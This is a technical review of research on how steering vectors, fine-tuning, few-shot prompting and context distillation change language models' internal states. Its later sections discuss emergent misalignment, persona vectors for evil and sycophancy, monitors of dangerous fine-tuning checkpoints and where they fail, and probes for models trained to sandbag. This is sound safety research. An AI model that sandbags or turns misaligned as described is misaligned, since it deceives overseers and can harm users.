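These are strong results for so few parameters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports a gap to full fine-tuning of 0.2% to 0.9% in the version with these results, and 0.4% to 1.5% in its ICML 2026 abstract. LoRA scored 1.7 points higher than the method on Qwen3-4B, although the abstract describes the method as consistently better than LoRA.

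The last column shows that single vectors, which add a constant shift, lost more accuracy than the linear edits on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, most of the extra loss came from the list operations, where the vectors reached 65.3%, the linear edit 74.0% and full fine-tuning 77.1%. This task therefore seems to need a shift that depends on the input, unlike the narrow tasks on which adapters add a nearly constant direction.

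The large gap between ReFT and the new edit is harder to interpret. Adila and Cooper's post describes ReFT as an edit to the MLP's output and credits the improvement to moving the edit after the skip connection. But ReFT as originally defined already edits the residual stream at the end of a layer. The methods also differ in which tokens they edit. In these experiments, ReFT edited either the last prompt token or up to seven tokens at each end of the prompt, while the code for the new method, SprocketLab's *steerling*, edits every token by default. A fair test of location would edit the same tokens with both methods.

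The gap also disappeared in one test of instruction tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. After a correction for length, judges preferred the linear edit's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 11.0% of the time. ReFT, with the same rank and an edit at every layer, also scored 11.0%, and full fine-tuning scored 11.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

### What each kind of change can do alone

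Adila and colleagues also prove that weight changes and activation edits can each do something the other can't. In a one-dimensional version of their example, a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is the MLP's contribution. Fine-tuning W_d can multiply F(x) by any number a but doesn't change x, so the output becomes x + aF(x). A linear edit after the block multiplies the whole sum by a number c, which gives c(x + F(x)).

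| Target | Fine-tuning W_d | Linear edit after the block | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + 3F(x) | Yes, a = 3 | No | Yes |
| 2x + 2F(x) | No | Yes, c = 2 | Yes |
| 2x + 6F(x) | No | No | Yes, a = 3 and c = 2 |

Let F(x) = x². Then inputs of 1 and 2 give block outputs of 2 and 6. The first target requires 4 and 14, so the edit would have to multiply the first output by 2 and the second by about 2.33.

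The example shows a difference between linear edits and changes to W_d, but it doesn't separate steering from fine-tuning in general. Full fine-tuning also changes W_g and W_u, so it can change F itself. A nonlinear edit can sometimes recover x from the sum. For positive x, an output of 6 can only come from x = 2, and from x the edit can compute any of the targets.

When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and activation edits jointly on Llama-3.2-1B, the two learned overlapping changes. On 100 Winogrande prompts, the shifts they caused in the model's internal states were highly correlated. But they were trained together to correct the same errors, and an edit and an adapter trained separately might not produce the same shift.

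To remove the overlap, the researchers forced the two methods to write in perpendicular directions. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the constrained pair beat unconstrained joint training in seven and full fine-tuning in six. Its advantage over a rank-16 LoRA adapter alone, which has slightly more parameters, was less clear. The pair was more accurate in five combinations, by at most 0.6 points, and less accurate in three, once by 5 points. So the evidence that the two methods play complementary roles is weak.

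### Equal accuracy and equal states

Adila and colleagues compared their trained edits with full fine-tuning on accuracy, but did not measure how far the edited hidden states were from the fine-tuned ones. Similar accuracy is only a coarse match in outputs, since two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them. The edits were trained end to end to produce the right answers, which they could do through any hidden states that worked.

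The training goal also explains how a linear edit can be sufficient in the paper even though the best linear copy of the oracle shift did poorly in the post. The copy was meant to match one particular fine-tuned model, but the paper's edits were trained to produce correct answers, which a linear edit may be able to do without matching that model.

A linear edit may still be able to follow a fine-tuned model despite the poor result. A fit that minimises squared distance may use its capacity on large differences that barely affect the output. In Quemy's GPT-2 experiments, for example, the top-variance directions had little effect on the output. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer enlarged an error by 20%, it would be about 18 times as large after 16 layers.

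The paper's case for linearity is incomplete. Adila and colleagues found that adding φ made little difference in Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, but they ran this comparison on Winogrande. Winogrande was the notable exception in the earlier post, where nonlinear edits usually did better than linear ones on 4-billion-parameter models. The paper's other comparisons offer some support for linearity, since φ added only 0.3 points in instruction tuning and 0.4 points after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

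Kunda and colleagues tested the first-order idea more directly, by converting trained weight updates into steering vectors. They multiplied a LoRA update by a number s and calculated how fast a layer's hidden state changed as s rose from zero. They then averaged this rate over many prompts to get a constant vector. The method assumes that the rate is the same for every prompt and that it stays at its initial value until s = 1. If a coordinate instead changes by s + s², the vector adds 1 where the full weight update would add 2.

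They trained adapters for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and tried every combination of the three. The table gives the percentage of outputs that showed a requested style when they applied the weight updates themselves, and when they applied the derived vectors at every layer:

| Model | Weight updates | Derived vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4 | 76.4 |
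| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 32.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 |

Converting the weight updates to vectors worked fairly well on Qwen but failed on much of the rest. On Mistral, the weight updates produced analogies in 77.5% of the outputs that should have had them, while the vectors did so in 0.3%. The rate for bullet points fell less, from 91.2% to 64.1%. A constant shift may be enough to choose a format but not to produce an analogy, which has to fit the question.

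The derived vectors were still useful for steering at a single layer, where they produced the requested style 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors. But updates large enough to change behaviour this much were often too large, or too dependent on the input, for a constant first-order edit to replace them. It is unclear from the results which of these was the cause. Vectors fitted directly to the fine-tuned models' outputs might have done better, as they did for image generators.

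## Few-shot prompts and fine-tuning compared layer by layer

Putting the same worked examples in a model's prompt or in its training data often improves accuracy by a similar amount. But measurements suggest that training usually doesn't make the weight change that would reproduce the prompt's effect. Some researchers describe in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning because the gains are similar. Their strongest argument is an exact identity that expresses a prompt's effect on one token as a change in the weights, though it doesn't establish whether training would make that change.

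### A prompt written as a weight change

Suppose the attention layer gives a token the output a without a prompt and a′ with it. The first matrix of the MLP, W, then receives a′ instead of a. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked what change to W would have the same effect if the attention output had stayed at a. The change has to satisfy

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Many matrices do. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

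ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the matrix by a confirms this, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels, leaving W(a′ − a). The matrix has rank 1 and doesn't affect inputs at right angles to a. The identity holds for changes of any size, unlike the first-order comparison of weight updates with activation edits.

The catch is that ΔW depends on the token. Here is an example in which W is the identity matrix:

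| Token | a, without the prompt | a′, with the prompt | What the token's ΔW does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Adds the first coordinate to the second |
| B | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | Adds half of the second coordinate to the first |
| C | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Nothing |

Token A's matrix leaves B at (0, 2), and B's leaves A at (1, 0). The sum of the two matrices gives the right result for both tokens, and no other matrix does. But the sum moves C to (2, 3), while the prompt leaves C where it was, so no single matrix works for all three. In general, one matrix can give the right result for as many tokens as the state has dimensions, provided their attention outputs are linearly independent. That would be 4,096 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, far fewer than the model has to handle.

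Dherin and colleagues add a′ − a to the MLP's output bias to account for the skip connection around it. This part of the weight change is a steering vector that differs for every token, and it matches the prompt as trivially as the token-by-token edit that Heyman and Vandeputte started from does.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position and to blocks with layer normalisation. Llama and Gemma models have no output bias to change, so *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference into other weights. Its method patches one layer at a time, so each layer passes on exactly the state the prompted model would have had.

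The patches were tested on Gemma 3 and Falcon models. At 32-bit precision, the patched Gemma model, run without any context, chose the same token as the prompted model at every step. At 16-bit precision, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more numerically stable patch restored it to 100%.

This is a state match at every layer, but only for the token being processed. Someone has to run the prompted model first to calculate the patch, then recalculate it for each new token. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many patches would give the same output. In theory, a patch to the last layer alone could reproduce the prompt's whole effect on the output, while all the earlier states stayed as they were without the prompt. They accept that the identity doesn't show that a transformer learns this way when it reads a prompt.

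### One patch for all tokens

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a fixed patch that works approximately for every token. It has two parts. One is the average of a′ − a over many tokens, which is a difference of means. The other is the matrix that best fits the individual tokens' changes by least squares. They fitted both at each layer of Gemma 3 1B, then removed the prompt and measured accuracy in percent:

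| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up one of 32 invented facts | 100 | 91 |

A fixed weight change can replace some prompts almost completely. It did much worse on capitals, and its accuracy on the invented facts fell significantly when questions were worded differently from those used to fit the patch. Gradient training might find a better fixed change than least squares did, so these results don't set an upper limit on what a fixed change can do. The results also cover only outputs, since Mazzawi and colleagues don't report how far the patched states were from the prompted ones.

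### The gradient-descent account

An older claim goes further and says that a model carries out gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. (Gradient descent is the usual way of training a network. It repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.)

In a simplified attention layer without softmax, a single weight change could exactly replace the context for every query. A token with query q receives the sum of (kⱼ·q)uⱼ over the context, where kⱼ and uⱼ are the keys and values. This sum equals the matrix Σuⱼkⱼᵀ times q, and this matrix is the same for every query.

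Now suppose the task is to predict y = wx from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting from w = 0. One gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives w = 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3. Attention gives the same answer if each key is an example's x, each value is 0.1 times its y, and the query is 3:

(1×3) × 0.2 + (2×3) × 0.4 = 3

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed a construction of this kind, and Dherin and colleagues recover it from their identity. Dherin and colleagues also found that, with ordinary softmax attention, the weight changes implied by a prompt still pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning, but they tested this on a transformer trained only for linear regression.

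Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such results are weak evidence about language models. The supporting studies either trained models directly on sequences of regression problems or chose the weights by hand. At the width of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would need query and key matrices with over 99.99% zero entries, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

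Shen and colleagues also note that the order of the examples affects a prompted model but can't affect full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all of them. That argument doesn't rule out that prompting works like training on one example at a time. But they found that in LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning on the examples changed the output probabilities differently from putting them in the prompt.

The main evidence from ordinary language models came from Damai Dai and colleagues, who reported that prompting and fine-tuning change attention outputs in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter models and found that their measure exaggerated the similarity because it rescaled every state to length 1 before subtracting the unprompted state. Suppose the unprompted state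 has length 1, and two unrelated changes each add √3 units at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine between the changes is 0, but the measure gives 0.25.

Without the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Models with random weights scored about as high, even though they can't learn in context. Trained models did better on a second measure, which compares changes in attention patterns, but only on some datasets.

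Deutch and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises partly because a prompt affects each layer only through the layers below it, while the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above. When they trained each layer using only its own prediction of the next token, the average similarity rose to 0.167, which is still low. Together these tests give little support to the claim that pretrained language models fine-tune themselves by gradient descent when they read examples, though some looser correspondence remains possible.

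### What the hidden states look like

An early comparison of hidden states seemed to support the view that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning produce the same internal state. In *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-2-7B an instruction and an example of sentiment analysis, either in the prompt or as LoRA training data. At the last layer, the prompted and fine-tuned states for the final token had a similarity of about 0.9. Both had almost zero similarity to the original model's state when it was given only the instruction and the question.

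This evidence is weaker than it looks. The similarity stayed high even when the example in the prompt showed an English-to-Czech translation and the model still had to judge sentiment, so the shared state may have more to do with the expected format than with learning the task. In the 13-billion-parameter version, both states were also similar to the unprompted one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity started high in the early layers, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the output.

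Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared the geometry of the states in much more detail in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They either gave the models up to five worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned them with LoRA, which made them about as accurate as five examples did.

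At each layer, Doimo and colleagues recorded the state of the last prompt token for every question. They estimated how densely the states crowd together around each point, using the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour. Each clear peak in density became the centre of a cluster. (If the dip between two peaks was small enough to be chance, they merged the peaks.) They then scored how well the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the correct answer letters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match:

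| Clusters compared with | Model setup | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects, best early layer | Five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answers, later layers | Five examples | Below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 | Below 0.05 |
| Answers, later layers | Fine-tuned | About 0.25 | About 0.45 | About 0.20 |

Without examples, the score for subjects was below 0.27, and fine-tuning changed the early layers little. So the examples mainly reorganised the first half of the network by subject, while fine-tuning mainly reorganised the second half by answer. The transition between the two halves was abrupt and occurred around layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

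The few-shot and fine-tuned states in the early layers don't match geometrically, which is a stronger result than a large distance between them would be. Adding a single steering vector to the fine-tuned states in an early layer shifts them all by the same amount, so it can't regroup them into the few-shot clusters at that layer.

However, some of the early clustering may come from text the prompts share rather than from a better grasp of the subject. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from a set with only five per subject. If each question's examples came from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all the questions in a subject shared the same five examples in different orders. In the late layers, the few-shot and fine-tuned clusters were much more alike in Llama-3-70B, which was more accurate, so the gap between them may shrink as models improve.

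Later results are mostly consistent with these findings. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning with CKA and finds the largest changes in the later layers. For models that process video, *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that the states of in-context learners follow the wording of the instructions more closely than the states of instruction-tuned models do.

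In the most direct follow-up, *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models the same examples either as a prompt or as LoRA training data. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of attention outputs on the answer tokens. As in Duan's experiment, the outputs were most alike near the first and last layers and poorly aligned in the middle.

Cosine similarities like these need a control for prompt length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) replaced the examples with random text in tests on 12 models, and attributes most of the apparent distortion from few-shot prompts to the added length. A fine-tuned model reads only the question, so part of the gap in *IA2* may come from prompt length rather than learning. Length alone is a less likely explanation for Doimo's clusters, because it wouldn't group questions by subject.

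### Training the states to match

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the attention outputs they produce with examples in the prompt, before fine-tuning them in the usual way. On movie-review sentiment with four examples, Qwen3-4B scored 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.4% with the examples in its prompt, and 90.4% after the two-stage training, which also made its confidence match its accuracy better. The two-stage models kept much of their similarity to the prompted model through the second stage, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove that similarity.

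However, a closer internal match didn't guarantee the right behaviour. On science questions that required a written answer, models trained only to match the attention outputs averaged 6.9%, compared with 37.5% for prompting and 35.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The match was approximate, and the remaining differences may have been in directions that affect the answer.

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) gives another reason for caution about internal training targets. He and Hu trained Llama-2-7B so that its attention would respond as strongly as possible to whether the prompt's examples had correct or scrambled labels. The response came within 0.5% of its mathematical maximum, yet on their main question-answering test the model did no better with correct labels than with scrambled ones. Much of the attention had moved to formatting and the text of the examples rather than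 the labels.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a prompt the way it answered with one. The original model, given the prompt, is the teacher, and a copy without the prompt is the student. Training reduces the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), some early versions trained a fixed text, such as a persona, into the model, while others trained in a model's own reasoning or new knowledge.

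Distillation on outputs alone trains a model to match the prompted model's outputs, so its earlier layers can still differ. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether this training also brings the earlier hidden states closer together. The closest experiment is in *IA2*, where Mishra and colleagues trained small Llama models on the prompted model's probabilities but reported only accuracy and calibration. On maths problems, the distilled model reached 36.1% accuracy, slightly above the prompted model's 34.6%. On sentiment, it reached only 55.9%, against 77.0% for the prompted model, so even the outputs didn't match well on new inputs for that task.

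Some methods explicitly train the student's hidden states to match the teacher's. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) adds a penalty at each layer for the distance between the two. The paper argues that this gives every LoRA layer a more direct training signal. Distillation without the penalty might still bring the states close together.

*When Context Returns* (2026) also provides some indirect evidence from behaviour. When distilled models were given their old prompt again, accuracy fell in 8 of 14 configurations, and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. This shows that a prompt can still affect a model that has already absorbed it, but not whether distillation reproduced the internal states that the prompt used to produce. If it did, adding the prompt again might push those states too far, much as doubling a steering coefficient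 can. If distillation instead produced the same answers through a different computation, the prompt might interfere with that computation.

A direct test would run the distilled model and the prompted original on the same responses and compare their states at each layer. It would need two baselines, the usual distance between two equally effective prompts and the distance caused by random text of the same length. In Doimo's results, examples in the prompt produced subject clusters in the early layers and fine-tuning did not, which gives some reason to expect a gap in those layers. But those fine-tuned models learned from correct answers, whereas a distilled model learns from the prompted teacher's full set of probabilities, which carries more information about how the prompt changed the model.

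## Using trait directions taken from prompts on fine-tuned models

A researcher can take the direction for one trait from a prompted model and measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along it, instead of comparing whole states. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persona Vectors*, which combines prompting, steering and fine-tuning in one method. They found that movement along the direction correlates with how strongly the model shows the trait after training. This is evidence that prompting and fine-tuning share a component, but that component may be a small part of what fine-tuning changes.

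### From system prompts to a measure of training

Chen and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Their method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of opposed system prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite, and a set of questions.
2. Let the model answer the questions under both prompts, and keep the answers in which the prompts worked. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) follows a similar recipe. It keeps a pair only if a judge model scores the answer with the trait at 50 or more out of 100 and the other answer below 50.
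3. Average the hidden states over the response tokens in each group and subtract. This difference of means is the persona vector.
4. Remove the system prompts, add the vector to the activations, and check that the trait appears.

To apply the vector to training, they took the average oracle shift (the fine-tuned state minus the original state) at the last prompt token and projected it onto the vector v:

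movement along the trait = (average oracle shift) · v / ‖v‖

Three of their eight kinds of training data were designed to show one of the traits. The other five contained medical advice, code, opinions and two sets of maths problems. Each kind had a sound version and two flawed ones.

Across these fine-tuned models, movement along a trait's vector correlated with the trait's score after training at 0.76 to 0.97. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues correlated movement along one trait's vector with scores for a different trait, which gave 0.34 to 0.86. The matching vector generally gave higher correlations, but the ranges overlap, so part of the correlation isn't specific to the trait, perhaps because flawed data tend to raise several bad traits at once.

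### How much of the shift lies along the direction

Suppose three fine-tuned models have average shifts of (1, 10, 0), (2, 0, 20) and (3, −30, 0), where the first coordinate is the trait direction, and their trait scores are 10, 20 and 30. The shift along the trait direction correlates perfectly with the trait score, yet only about 1% of each shift's squared length lies along that direction. The other 99% could have any effect, including effects that a prompt for the trait never has.

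The figure to report alongside the correlation is therefore

share = (shift · v)² / (‖shift‖² ‖v‖²)

which is the square of the cosine between the two. The share would be 100% on every input if fine-tuning only added a multiple of v, the case that *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about persona vectors, describes as literally equivalent to steering.

Blank and colleagues found close alignment in subliminal learning, but this is a favourable case because the prompted model wrote the training data. For models trained on flawed advice or code, nobody seems to have published how much of the change from fine-tuning lies along a prompt-derived direction.

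The nearest measurement uses a direction from a different source. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code. Their direction is the average state on misaligned responses minus the average on aligned ones, taken from fine-tuned models rather than prompts. Squaring their cosines gives the shares:

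| Training method | Cosine with the misalignment direction | Share of squared length | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 1.0%, in the opposite direction | 0.3% |

A random direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions would capture about 0.02% of the shift, so 2.9% is far above chance but still a small part of the shift. These shares are for average shifts, and the shares on individual inputs are probably smaller.

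Much of the rest of the shift in Drake and Eberstadt's data ran opposite to a second direction, from the original base model to its instruction-tuned version. The fine-tuned instruct models' shifts had cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with this direction, which accounts for 56% to 64% of their squared length. This happened with both secure and insecure code, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. So most of the shift was a general loss of instruction tuning that didn't by itself cause misalignment. The training format may have contributed, because it left out the usual chat markers.

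Training can also change how a model's states vary between prompts, which a constant shift cannot do. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a Qwen3 model many personas to play and estimated how many directions its states varied along from one persona to another. After training on insecure code, the states varied along fewer directions, especially in layers near the output. The result comes from one training run per condition.

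*Personality Vector* (2025) reveals little about whether prompting and fine-tuning shift a model's internal states in the same way. It reports cosine similarities above 0.90 at every layer between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompted to have a personality and a version fine-tuned to have it, but it compares whole states without first subtracting those of the unprompted original model.

The part of the shift outside the trait direction may not be noise. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) split the shifts in four models into learned features and found most of the movement in a few of them. Researchers could therefore try to name the other large features as well as the one they were looking for.

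### Direction or distance?

Movement along a vector could also correlate with a trait because some datasets change a model more than others. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They rebuilt Chen's evil vector from the released prompts and tracked movement along it while fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. They called a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) dangerous if over 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

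They fitted several monitors on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three others. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement along the evil vector, linear model | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
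| Length of the average shift, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven trait directions, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

The seven directions also came from system prompts, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A random forest, which can learn nonlinear rules, detected dangerous checkpoints very well with these directions, but missed 43.9% of them with seven random directions. So directions taken from prompts carry information about what training did.

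The length of the shift, which ignores direction, ranked the checkpoints slightly better than the evil vector alone did. Chen's cross-trait baseline partly controls for this, since a model that moves a long way will often move along several trait vectors, which raises the baseline too. A direct comparison with the length of the shift would be a better control.

However, length alone can't explain the results. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless training moved the model 72% and 65% as far in the seven trait coordinates as the dangerous training did. Yet in all four models, under 0.5% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints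 in this test.

### Steering during and after training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to prevent or undo the effects of training. Subtracting a vector from a fine-tuned model's activations reduced the trait, but strong steering damaged general ability. Adding the vector during training worked better. If the training data favour a value of 3 along the trait direction and steering already supplies it, training does not need to change the weights to produce that value, so the shift disappears when steering stops.

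The same arithmetic may explain a result from Drake and Eberstadt. They steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random vectors of the same size caused no increase. If the weights would otherwise learn a value of 3 along the direction, and steering subtracts 3 during training, the weights have to learn 6 to reach the same value, and the extra 3 appears when the steering is switched off. Drake and Eberstadt instead conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the trait is one part of a wider solution. The simpler explanation also fits their finding that steering towards the direction during training failed to produce broad misalignment.

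When a direction is projected out, however, training can't compensate by pushing harder along it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) projected out directions taken only from prompts. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences between the model's internal states under the two prompts gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, and these subspaces overlapped heavily.

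Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the prompt-derived directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results are the best causal evidence that prompts and harmful fine-tuning use some of the same internal directions. However, removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it may have blocked learning from these data more generally. All the results come from one model.

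### Probes and vectors moved between models

Nghiem's monitors transferred well between datasets when the training method stayed the same. When the researchers moved them from LoRA to full fine-tuning without adjustment, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitors missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. Full fine-tuning had moved the models as far as they would go by the tenth step, so a threshold set on LoRA was no longer suitable. The monitors also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

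A probe can work on one trained model and fail on another with the same behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested deception probes on models trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The probes generally gave one model, Cedar, higher scores than both the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Cedar with its full ability unlocked by a password. They did not work on a second sandbagging model, Oak.

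The paper also describes a problem with training a probe on prompted sandbagging. If the model under investigation already sandbags, its answers under a normal prompt are mislabeled as honest in the probe's training data. Taking the examples from a different model avoids this, but a weaker model's honest failures can look like sandbagging.

Transfer seems easier for a concept that training has made widely available in the model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of five words a model had learned to keep secret. The probes transferred across prompting conditions, such as asking for a hint or provoking a refusal, and across two fine-tuning protocols. But every model tested had been fine-tuned, so the results don't show that a probe from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned would work.

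Steering vectors can transfer in both directions between earlier and later versions of a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished chat model. Chen's method depends on this kind of stability because it applies the original model's direction to a fine-tuned model.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) took a vector from a fine-tuned model and applied it to the original. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers when told to be evil, so they couldn't extract a vector from it. They extracted one from a public version fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original, whose average evil score peaked at 61.6 out of 100. The original model could therefore still use a direction that they couldn't extract by prompting it, though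 they didn't compare the vector with random ones.

### Traits without a useful direction

That experiment was part of an audit of 53 traits in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues sorted the traits by how the model responded as they increased the steering coefficient:

| Class | Score without steering | Average gain at the highest coefficient | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
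| Natural | 70 or more | At most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Natural traits already score near the ceiling, so movement along their vectors can't predict much of an increase in behaviour. Hallucination and sycophancy, two of Chen's three traits, were among those with the largest gains, so the original correlations came from favourable cases.

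*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering scored about as well as prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviour (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much worse on character types such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge an identity requires.

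Even when steering scored well, it made responses less coherent, with an average coherence of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting. For most kinds of behaviour, the trait score rose at small steering coefficients and fell at larger ones. Moving a model further along a persona vector therefore may not increase the trait, and Chen's correlation should weaken if training moves a model far enough.

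### Dependence on the wording of the prompt

The share of a shift that lies along a prompt-derived direction also depends on which prompts the researcher used. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to capture whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He built 36 versions in each of ten models by pairing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, while keeping the task text identical.

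Two directions built from the same pair of prompts on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. If fine-tuning moved a model exactly along one of two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.37, the other direction would account for 14% of the squared length of that change.

The probe's score was just as sensitive to the choice of prompts. In four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The score rose with model size for 21 pairs of prompts and fell for 15, so a researcher who used one pair could have reported either trend. Using more prompts would help much more than adding test items.

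Persona vectors are probably less fragile, because researchers average over several system prompts for each trait. When Nghiem and colleagues had another model paraphrase all 70 of their prompts, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the originals, with a minimum of 0.65. AUROC hardly changed, but at the same threshold the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints, up from 1.8%. Paraphrasing is also a milder change than Noël's, which altered the whole framing. Anyone measuring the share should repeat the measurement with several independently written sets of prompts.

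### Acting paranoid and being trained on paranoid choices

A prompted trait and a trained one can differ even in behaviour. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) trained models on 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with four possible reactions. Models trained for paranoia had to output only the number of a suspicious reaction, so they never practised writing paranoid text. The paranoid Llama-3-8B gave 89% of its probability to threatening interpretations of ambiguous events, compared with 18% for a version trained on healthy reactions.

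When Milano and Marocco told the original Qwen2.5-14B to "act paranoid", it mixed suspicious remarks with reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek help. The fine-tuned model gave no such disclaimers. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who had gone silent and friends who spread rumours. Milano and Marocco see the prompted role-play as a performance and the fine-tuned behaviour as a lasting change in how the model interprets events.

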